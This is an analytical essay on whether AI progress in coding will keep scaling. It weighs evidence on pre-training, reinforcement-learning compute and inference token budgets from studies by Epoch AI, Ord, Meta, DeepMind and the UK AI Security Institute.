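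Benchmarks can't easily settle these doubts, because the doubts concern how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, and a test stops being unfamiliar once developers train with it in mind. But Sutskever's story of the two bugs is a single anecdote from 2025, and it is little evidence of how often such failures happen or whether newer models still make them.

### How sceptical forecasts have fared

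Sceptics have underestimated scaling before. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many readers scoffed at the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, because OpenAI had made a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and got only moderate gains on benchmarks. Within two years, Gwern thought his case for scaling had held up.

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, projected diminishing returns to compute in coding. It used data from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which models of various sizes made many attempts at each of 23 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the success rates. Lohn converted the result back into a pass rate and expressed the compute in dollars, assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. On this curve,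 a $10 million model solves a problem about 64% of the time and a $100 million model about 74%. Extending the curve, Lohn expected a billion-dollar model to reach only about 80% and a trillion-dollar model about 90%.

The record on HumanEval had already passed both figures when Lohn published. GPT-4 with adaptations for programming had reached 94.4%, while GPT-4 without them scored 67% on the full benchmark. Such adaptations typically let a model write several programs, run them and revise the ones that fail. Lohn estimated that reaching 94.4% through larger training runs alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. He took this as proof that inventive use of existing models could achieve more than scale. That is true of training compute, but repeated attempts use more inference compute, so part of the gain still came from compute. Lohn expected further gains from combining the adaptations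 with a larger model.

His forecast about the growth of compute did worse. He noted that the gaps between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. He inferred that diminishing returns were already making companies reluctant to spend. OpenAI released GPT-5 about 880 days after GPT-4, with several other models in between. Training compute may well be growing more slowly than in the 2010s, as Lohn found, but Epoch AI calculates that it has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

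Ord's forecast is still mostly untested. He expected a little slowing in 2026, and the Epoch Capabilities Index showed none, but his prediction was mainly about 2027 and later. Forecasters who expected fast progress have also revised their dates. Daniel Kokotajlo once gave 2027 as his median date for AI that could replace 99% of remote jobs, but he has since chosen a later one. Over a longer period, however, most revisions have been toward earlier dates. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord describes how, within five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years away to about 5.

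Many experts still expect a long wait. Ord cites Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. He also cites surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The expected wait was about 30% shorter in the second survey, but the 80% intervals of the combined forecasts still stretched from years to centuries. In Epoch AI's summary of leading forecasts from 2023, every 80% interval is at least 50 years wide. Writing all of a company's software is far less than automating all remote work, so coding could be automated much earlier.

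### Where the two cases part

Both sides accept that loss falls slowly as training compute grows, but they disagree about how much a small fall in loss improves a model's abilities. Jakub Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.7, while Ord thinks that adding more chips to pre-training is becoming less effective in practice, even if the official scaling law continues to hold. They also disagree about whether RL training will still be a good investment once it costs as much as pre-training.

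The dispute about compute per task is mostly about price. Ord thinks agents' best results are becoming unaffordable, while Redwood Research thinks costs have kept pace with the value of the work. Testing the newest models at several fixed spending limits would help decide between these views, if evaluators used real prices.

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both rates continued and training runs took as long as they do now, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would double every year. Companies could keep that up for a while by giving more of their chips to training, but not indefinitely. Optimists expect better algorithms, some of them found by AI, to make up for slower growth in compute, while Ord considers the slowdown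 the main reason to expect slower progress.

Optimists treat steady gains across dozens of benchmarks as evidence of general ability, but Sutskever and Ord suspect that training aimed at checkable tasks raises scores more than it raises ability. Results on new tests, which developers could not have trained for, would be more informative than another record score on an old one.

The last disagreement is about how well test results reflect performance on real work. Sutskever thinks AI's economic effect is far behind what its test scores suggest, and Ramez Naam thinks time horizons greatly overstate what agents can do on the job. Sutskever nonetheless expects AI to spread through the economy and have a strong effect. The gap between scores and economic impact could mean the models lack some ability, or that companies are still learning to use them. Studies of finished work can help distinguish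 these explanations if they record how much of the work people accept without correction.

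## What more training compute buys

Developers can use more training compute for pre-training or RL training, and since 2024 the returns have differed sharply. The clearest public example of extra pre-training is GPT-4.5, whose coding performance was disappointing. The evidence on RL training comes from a few OpenAI charts and a growing number of academic experiments, nearly all on models much smaller than the leading ones.

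### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the price of pre-training

GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. It lacked the RL training that teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Apart from some new supervision techniques, OpenAI fine-tuned it much like GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025), so comparing the two comes fairly close to isolating the effect of pre-training. The scores below are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), which also lists o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

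| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software projects) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance software jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics exam) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, so the extra pre-training helped. But it gained only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, where o3-mini, which tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper, scored 23 points higher than GPT-4.5. On the freelance jobs, o3-mini was far behind both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 therefore trailed the reasoning models on the coding test that companies quoted most, but not on all software work.

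Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" for the company. The name refers to an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. tmychow's figures imply about seven times as much for GPT-4.5, 2.5 × 10²⁶, although both numbers are rough.

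OpenAI's later models also did better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT-4.1, which like GPT-4.5 answers without reasoning first, scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports 74.9% for GPT-5. OpenAI may have changed its test set-up between releases, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

GPT-5 probably reached that score with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI (2025) attributes the drop to the relative costs of pre-training and post-training, which covers all later training, including RL. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. After reasoning models arrived, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training was still so small. In Epoch AI's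 illustration, a developer spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and reach the same performance by doing more post-training. Epoch AI based the tenfold saving on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time. RL training on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to run through every practice task. Developers also need to run many experiments and collect good tasks before risking a big run. Anthropic was ahead on coding at the time. The estimate for GPT-5 also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are included.

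### Whether pre-training returns had ended

Some observers concluded from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 that pre-training no longer produced worthwhile gains. Others thought RL training was temporarily the cheaper way to improve models, and that developers would return to pre-training once that changed.

To test whether returns to pre-training compute had ended, tmychow looked for models that differed in little else. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024, so its methods had little time to change. GPT-4.5 scored as well as or better than the trend between compute and benchmark scores in that family predicted. On this account, GPT-4.5 felt like a letdown because so many improved models had come out since GPT-4. However, fine-tuning had become more effective between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so some of the apparent return on pre-training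 could be a return on fine-tuning.

Later events fit the second explanation better. In September 2025, Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could raise post-training compute tenfold every four months, and reasoned that such growth could not last much more than a year because post-training would soon use as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI trained a new base model for GPT-5.5 in 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. This suggests the company still expected pre-training to be worthwhile, but it does not show how much pre-training improved the model.

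### Code as training text

Extra compute helps more with some kinds of code than others. *Scaling Laws for Code* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 pre-training experiments on models of up to 14 billion parameters, which took over 336,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). In the main experiment, the team trained 420 small models, covering ten model sizes and six amounts of text, from 2 billion to 64 billion tokens, for each of seven programming languages. They then fitted a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's to each language.

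In every programming language, adding data lowered the loss more than enlarging the model did. Python had the highest exponents, so its loss kept falling fastest as models and data grew, while the loss for Rust, which has strict rules, levelled off early. C# had the lowest irreducible loss, the part that no amount of training removes. Python had the highest, because programmers can write the same thing in many ways in Python and a model can't predict which one comes next.

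Yang and colleagues also compared repeated data with new data. They trained some models twice on the same 64 billion tokens of one language, and others once on those tokens plus 64 billion tokens of a second language. For Java, replacing the second pass with C# cut the loss by about 20%, from 0.903 to 0.718. Six of the seven languages gained from mixing, while Python did slightly worse with most partners. The same compute therefore usually improves a model more when used on new code than on repeated code, and the supply of good code may limit pre-training before the supply of chips does.

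All these results are about loss in models much smaller than commercial ones. Loss on code is an imperfect guide to whether an agent can find a bug in a large project. GPT-4.5 presumably predicted text far better than o3-mini, yet it fixed far fewer of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

### How RL training uses compute

In a typical RL run, the model attempts each problem several times. The algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Most of the compute goes to generating attempts and calculating these adjustments.

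With this procedure, the model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt gets the same mark, because no attempt is better than the average. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem half the time, the 16 marks will almost never be identical. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, all 16 attempts succeed in about 85% of rounds, and the compute for those rounds is wasted. The same happens with problems the model almost never solves. As a model improves on a fixed set of problems, a growing share of its training compute goes to problems it no longer learns from.

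### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how performance rises during such runs. The group, mostly from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours and arrived at a training recipe called ScaleRL. Its runs follow an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The formula applies to one model and one set of training data, so A is not a ceiling on RL training in general.

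Suppose that a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, that B is 1, and that C_mid is 1 unit of compute:

| Compute | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The next tenfold increase adds about 3 points, rather than the 16 that the first three rows would suggest, and after that the gain is almost nothing. How quickly the gains level off depends on B. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, which is 81 times when B is 1 and 9 times when B is 2. The group's own fits for ScaleRL gave a B of about 2, so most of the gain in a run came within a single tenfold increase in compute.

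Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers. The group tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems every 100 training steps. To see whether early results predict later ones, the group fitted the curve to the first part of a run and then let the run continue. For the largest run, it used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the pass rate up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, it used 16,000 GPU-hours to predict the results up to 45,000. The later points fell close to the predicted curves in both cases. Three repeats of a smaller ScaleRL run gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another.

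Those predictions extend only two or three times beyond the data, while companies have raised RL compute tenfold from one model to the next. The method also works only with stable recipes. Some alternatives the group tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and an early curve doesn't show whether that will happen.

### What raises the ceiling

Different recipes on the same model reached different ceilings. For example, using higher precision in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of the group's early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, a larger gain than a hundredfold increase in compute would have produced on the old curve once it had flattened. The precision matters because the chips that generate the attempts and the chips that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and this mismatch interferes with training. With all the improvements in place,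 removing any one changed the ceiling little and mostly made training less efficient.

The ceiling also rose when Khatri and colleagues stopped giving the model problems it already solved at least 90% of the time, as one would expect if easy problems waste compute. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 slowed the early part of the run but led to a higher final pass rate.

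The size of the underlying model mattered most for the choice between pre-training and RL training. Llama 4 Scout passed the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling. Pre-training therefore raises the return on later RL training. This gives developers another reason to go back to pre-training when RL gains slow, besides the falling price advantage that Epoch AI described.

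These results are less certain to hold for coding agents. The group ran one experiment that mixed mathematics with programming problems, and the pass rates for both followed the predicted curves. The group left training on multi-step work with tools to later research.

### New environments and repeated attempts

In October 2026, He, Chen and colleagues studied training on such work in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They asked whether a developer should expand the training data with more environments (the software, tools and rules the agent works in), new tasks, or further attempts at tasks the model has already tried. They trained models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters from the open-weight Qwen3 family, and checked the results on two other model families. The tasks included fixing software, using websites and apps, and solving mathematics problems with a Python tool.

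For each of these, they raised the quantity D about 32-fold while holding the others fixed, and fitted a formula:

L = K × D^(−α) + L∞

L is the negative logarithm of the agent's success rate, so it falls to zero as success approaches 100%. K is a constant, L∞ is the part of L that more of this kind of data cannot remove, and α measures how quickly the rest shrinks. The last column of the table shows the success rate an agent at 30% would reach after one doubling if L∞ were zero, the most favourable assumption.

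| What the developer doubles | α, mathematics and code | α, software repair | Fall in the removable loss, software repair | Success, from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 0.39 | 24% | 40% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 0.24 | 15% | 36% |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 0.10 | 7% | 33% |

These exponents are for the 8-billion-parameter model. Environments ranked first, tasks second and attempts last in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. He et al. defend that order but not the exact values, which varied between settings.

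The exponents for environments and tasks measure the gains from more varied practice, not from more compute. The number of training steps stayed the same in those tests, and the number of tokens changed by less than 4%. Only the test of repeated attempts used more compute, with up to 32 times as many tokens, and it produced the smallest gains. A developer who multiplies RL compute without building new environments should therefore expect a poor return, much as Yang and colleagues found when they repeated the same code in pre-training.

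New environments help most when they are very different from familiar ones, such as a new software project or website. The exponent for these was 0.44, compared with 0.28 for changes to the tools or rules within a familiar environment. With few environments, adding tasks had almost no effect. Developers can generate training data automatically, but too much of it harms the model. Performance began to collapse at about nine synthetic environments per real environment, and at only 1.4 synthetic attempts per real attempt.

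He and colleagues also calculated how best to divide a growing compute budget. For ten times the compute, their formula gives about 2.2 times the environments, 1.9 times the tasks, 1.3 times the attempts and a model 1.8 times as large. In a test at a budget they had not used to fit the formula, this split was up to 1.7 times as efficient as the common practice of adding attempts. In effect, the slope of an RL scaling curve depends partly on how many good environments a developer can build.

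### Scaling laws in games

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied RL scaling without language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they trained small neural networks to play Starpilot, a spaceship game, and Craftax, a survival game. Their largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's pre-training compute. They fitted their formulas to small runs, compared the predictions with runs ten times larger, and then used the formulas to set up a run 100 times larger.

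The average game score was hard to predict because it moved in jumps. The team instead ranked agents with an Elo score, the system used to rank chess players, by counting how often one agent outscored another on the same game levels. Elo rose steadily with compute C:

Elo = d × log₁₀(C) + constant

The slope d was 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, an agent with ten times the compute of another would beat it on about 80% of levels in Starpilot and 78% in Craftax. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.44 in one game and 0.43 in the other. On a logarithmic scale, slightly more than half of each increase in compute should therefore go to practice and the rest to a larger model.

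The Elo trend shows no ceiling and ScaleRL's curve does, partly because they use different measures. A pass rate cannot exceed 100%, but an Elo score can keep rising as long as each agent beats the last. Zheng and colleagues also warn against expecting a scaling law in every environment. In Craftax, the best model size shrank over part of the range as compute grew, possibly because what an agent already did well dominated its experience and hindered learning new skills. The same could happen to coding agents, but results from small networks playing games are weak evidence of how often it would.

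### Exchanging RL compute for inference compute

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord tries to estimate the return on RL compute at the largest companies from OpenAI's two charts for o1, as part of his case that scaling is becoming unaffordable. Both charts plot accuracy on a school mathematics exam over a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that a given improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases of RL compute as of inference compute, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more RL training.

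OpenAI's chart for o3 has a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in RL compute. Ord's factor is rounded. If the readings are exact, a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times the RL compute on the o1 chart and 7,400 times on the o3 chart. Ord also found that o3, with ten times the RL compute of o1, needed only about a third as many tokens for the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, although OpenAI has not said how much it used.

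Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match another 100-fold increase in pre-training compute, the usual step between whole-numbered GPT models. He starts from earlier estimates that inference compute must grow about 1,000-fold to match such a step, then doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, to convert inference compute to RL compute. An error in either conversion would change the answer many times over.

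Ord's argument about cost is less speculative. The table sets pre-training at 1 and assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute helps as much as tripling inference compute.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total for ten times the RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The gain is the same in every row, but the extra compute needed rises from almost nothing to nearly ten times the compute of the entire training run. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind.

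Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too thin for a firm exchange rate. OpenAI's charts have few points, and the slope may depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Its objection that the o1 axes had no numbers is weaker, because Ord found a later version of the chart with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range.

Better training methods are the more serious objection. Epoch AI points out that ScaleRL climbed more than twice as steeply as an older algorithm in the same experiments. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently in 2024, when RL was a small part of training costs, and has probably improved its methods and practice tasks since. In the ScaleRL formula, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, Ord's exchange rate corresponds to a B of about 0.3, far below the 2 that Khatri and colleagues measured. The comparison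 is loose, because their steep curve levelled off at a pass rate of 61% and would never have reached 80%. What looks like diminishing returns can be a steep climb to a low ceiling, which a developer would address with a larger model or new tasks, or a slow climb to a high ceiling, which a developer would address with more compute.

The slope may be shallow partly because attempts grow longer during training. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A gain that rose linearly with the logarithm of the steps would then look half as steep when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

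Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, adding inference compute is often cheaper than adding RL compute. But it notes that RL training also lets models do some tasks, including many of METR's, that they could not do with any amount of inference. These tasks matter more for long agentic work than the mathematics exam does. Ord would reply that such tasks still need long, expensive runs. Epoch AI largely accepts this, but expects the cost of a fixed level of ability to fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

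### From academic runs to the largest ones

The largest ScaleRL run took 100,000 GPU-hours. xAI trained Grok 4 on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which would use that many GPU-hours in 30 minutes, ignoring differences between chips. Academic runs are still useful because researchers can change one thing at a time and publish the results. They provide good evidence that training recipes differ in the best performance they can reach, that larger pre-trained models gain more from RL training, and that training on varied problems works better than repeating the same ones. Companies rarely publish such comparisons.

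The fitted numbers transfer less well. The ceiling of 0.61 is for one small model on one collection of mathematics problems, and the exponents measured by He and colleagues differed even between models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. A leading company has larger models and private training environments, so its curve may flatten much earlier or much later. Ord noted in late 2025 that OpenAI, to his knowledge, had published RL training curves only for the mathematics exam. Success rates on long coding tasks, measured at several points in one large RL run, would be much better evidence of what more RL compute does for agents.

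## What more compute per task buys, and at what price

Outsiders can measure the return on inference compute more easily than the return on training compute, because anyone with access to a model can raise its token budget and rerun it. In the broadest such study so far, published in June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave up to 12 models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The extra tokens helped a great deal on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others.

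### How the study worked

The main experiment tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model ran on five benchmarks using the same harness. The team added earlier AISI results for two cyber benchmarks, one with ten models and one with five.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study |
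|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Technical jobs on a command line | 86 | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 100 | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million |
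| Cyber CTFs | Short hacking challenges | 71 | – | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | A simulated attack on a company network | 1 | – | 100 million |

The budgets are so large because an agent rereads its working text before each command, and those tokens count toward the budget. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro comes to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published sources and found that 42 gave no token limit. The public rankings for the two software benchmarks limit time or turns instead, so they checked how many tokens their own agents had used when they reached those limits.

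In the main experiment, every model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions. In one, the harness replied to every submission with the same message, that it had saved the answer. In the other, called oracle feedback, it reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned. An agent could submit up to 999 times and got credit if any submission was correct, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The scores without feedback therefore measure whether an agent ever found the answer, not whether a user would have received it. When the team counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks but held up on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that found a correct answer kept it.

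The team calculated the growth rate at the end of the tested range as

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(cap) is the score at the full budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half the budget. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.30, the team's one-point threshold for diminishing returns means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues then compared scores at the top of each usual range with scores at the larger budgets they tested. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in budget, so that the rows can be compared.

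| Benchmark | Increase in budget | Average gain (points) | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on both software benchmarks were small, but the TerminalBench budget grew by only 37%, so its gain of 1.3 points corresponds to a rate not far below that of FrontierMath. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, as were all ten models on the short hacking challenges at 50 million and three of the five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The rates are rough, because the gains varied widely between models. The TerminalBench gain is uncertain by about 1 point either way, so its rate could be anywhere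 from 2 to 16 points per tenfold increase in budget, and the FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems.

Scores on SWE-Bench Pro flattened because agents repeated themselves, not because they ran out of tokens. With oracle feedback, 69% of attempts ended in a correct answer, 31% ended because the agent kept submitting much the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% used up the budget, so a higher limit could hardly have helped. The harness stopped an agent once a second model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. A harness that pushed agents toward new ideas might have produced a steeper curve. McFadyen and colleagues stress that flat results apply to their set-up and may hide gains that other methods would find. Faulty tasks may also hold the score down.

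On SWE-Bench Pro, letting agents resubmit raised scores much more than giving them a larger budget. Between the first submission and the best result, scores rose by 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 10 on TerminalBench. Agents made 90% of the SWE-Bench Pro gain within four submissions. Oracle feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with it and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Programmers can get some of this feedback from their own tests, but those tests seldom show whether a change is correct as reliably as a benchmark's hidden tests do.

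### Why newer models use tokens better

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two attempts. Reliability is how often it succeeds on those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs per solution. They fitted each part against release date and task difficulty. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

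| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |

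Newer models improved mostly by solving tasks that older ones could not, and by solving them more consistently. On TerminalBench, FrontierMath and the hacking challenges, the ability to solve new tasks improved most on the harder ones. Token use fell less consistently, and on SWE-Bench Pro it dropped by about a fifth over roughly ten months of releases.

On the same three benchmarks, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so the gap between old and new models widens as the budget grows. A test with a small budget can therefore miss much of the progress. This implies that better training raises the return on inference compute, just as Khatri and colleagues found that a larger pre-trained model raises the return on RL training. A forecast that holds the slope of today's curves fixed would then be too low for future models. However, AISI notes in its companion post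 on the study, *More compute, more capability*, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### The 25% gain on software tasks

The companion post and the study seem to disagree mainly because they measure gains from different starting budgets. The post reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%, while the study found gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points beyond the usual budgets.

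Evaluators have run SWE-Bench Pro with limits of 50 to 250 turns, or about 0.5 to 16 million tokens. The 25% gain that McFadyen and colleagues measured between 1 and 10 million tokens falls within this range. Evaluators who allow 250 turns therefore already get this gain and have little left to gain from a higher limit, while those who stop at 50 turns miss most of it.

The largest token budget in the TerminalBench range, 7.3 million tokens, corresponds to a time limit of 3.3 hours, but the median task has a limit of only 15 minutes. AISI says that scores keep rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. That fits the study only if the typical budget is about 1 million tokens, near the bottom of the range. From that starting point, TerminalBench scores have a lot of room to rise, mostly within budgets that some evaluators already use.

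The 25% figure is also ambiguous, because it could mean a relative increase or 25 percentage points. Averaged over the models, a single attempt with the full budget solved about 66% of TerminalBench tasks, so the score at 1 million tokens was about 53% if the increase was relative and about 41% if it was in percentage points. Either way, a company that moves its agents from 1 to 10 million tokens per task gets a better score on these benchmarks, but moving from 10 to 100 million would not repeat the gain on SWE-Bench Pro.

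### Tokens and human working time

Longer tasks can still absorb larger budgets. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking challenges, and for each one recorded the fewest tokens with which any agent had succeeded. Plotted against the time a skilled person needs, these minimums roughly follow a power law:

T = c × h^γ

T is the number of tokens, h is the human working time, and c is a constant. Estimates of the exponent γ range from about 0.7 to 1.0. At 1.0, an agent needs twice the tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long, and at 0.7 it needs 1.6 times as many. Because the pattern holds even for the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI thinks the minimum token count reflects the work in the task and not only waste. Tasks scatter widely around the line, and AISI has tested the relation only on software and cyber tasks.

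The post also gives rounded figures of thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week, but these do not fit the exponent.

| Step | Increase in human time | Increase in tokens with γ from 0.7 to 1.0 | Increase in the rounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute to hour | 60-fold | 18- to 60-fold | About 1,000-fold |
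| Hour to 40-hour week | 40-fold | 13- to 40-fold | About 1,000-fold |

Fitting the rounded figures would require an exponent of about 1.7 for the first step and 1.9 for the second. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even if "thousands" meant 9,000 and "millions" meant 1 million, tokens would grow 111-fold between a minute and an hour.

One case from the same post provides a check on the rounded figures. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Extrapolating from that point with the fitted exponents gives 1.5 to 3.7 million tokens for an hour of human work, 25,000 to 210,000 for a minute, and 49 to 60 million for a 40-hour week. The rounded figure for an hour is therefore about right, but the one for a minute is too low and the one for a week is more than ten times too high. Billions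 of tokens might be closer to what models actually use on very long projects than to the minimum they need. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

AISI's estimate of the cyber time horizon rose about sevenfold when the token budget rose twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million. If tokens were the only limit, the larger budget would have let agents complete tasks 20 to 72 times as long. Agents also fail for reasons that more tokens do not fix.

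### One long attempt or ten short ones

A user with 10 million tokens can use them all on one attempt or split them among several. McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt with the full budget to ten attempts with a tenth of it each, and counted the task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten short attempts pull ahead |
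|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Splitting the budget across several attempts helped most on questions that need no tools. On the software benchmarks and FrontierMath, a short attempt often ends before the agent has made much progress, so splitting helped only near the largest budgets. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is also far lower than simple probability suggests, because each attempt has fewer tokens and copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. If an agent solved a task 30% of the time and its attempts were independent, that chance would be 97%.

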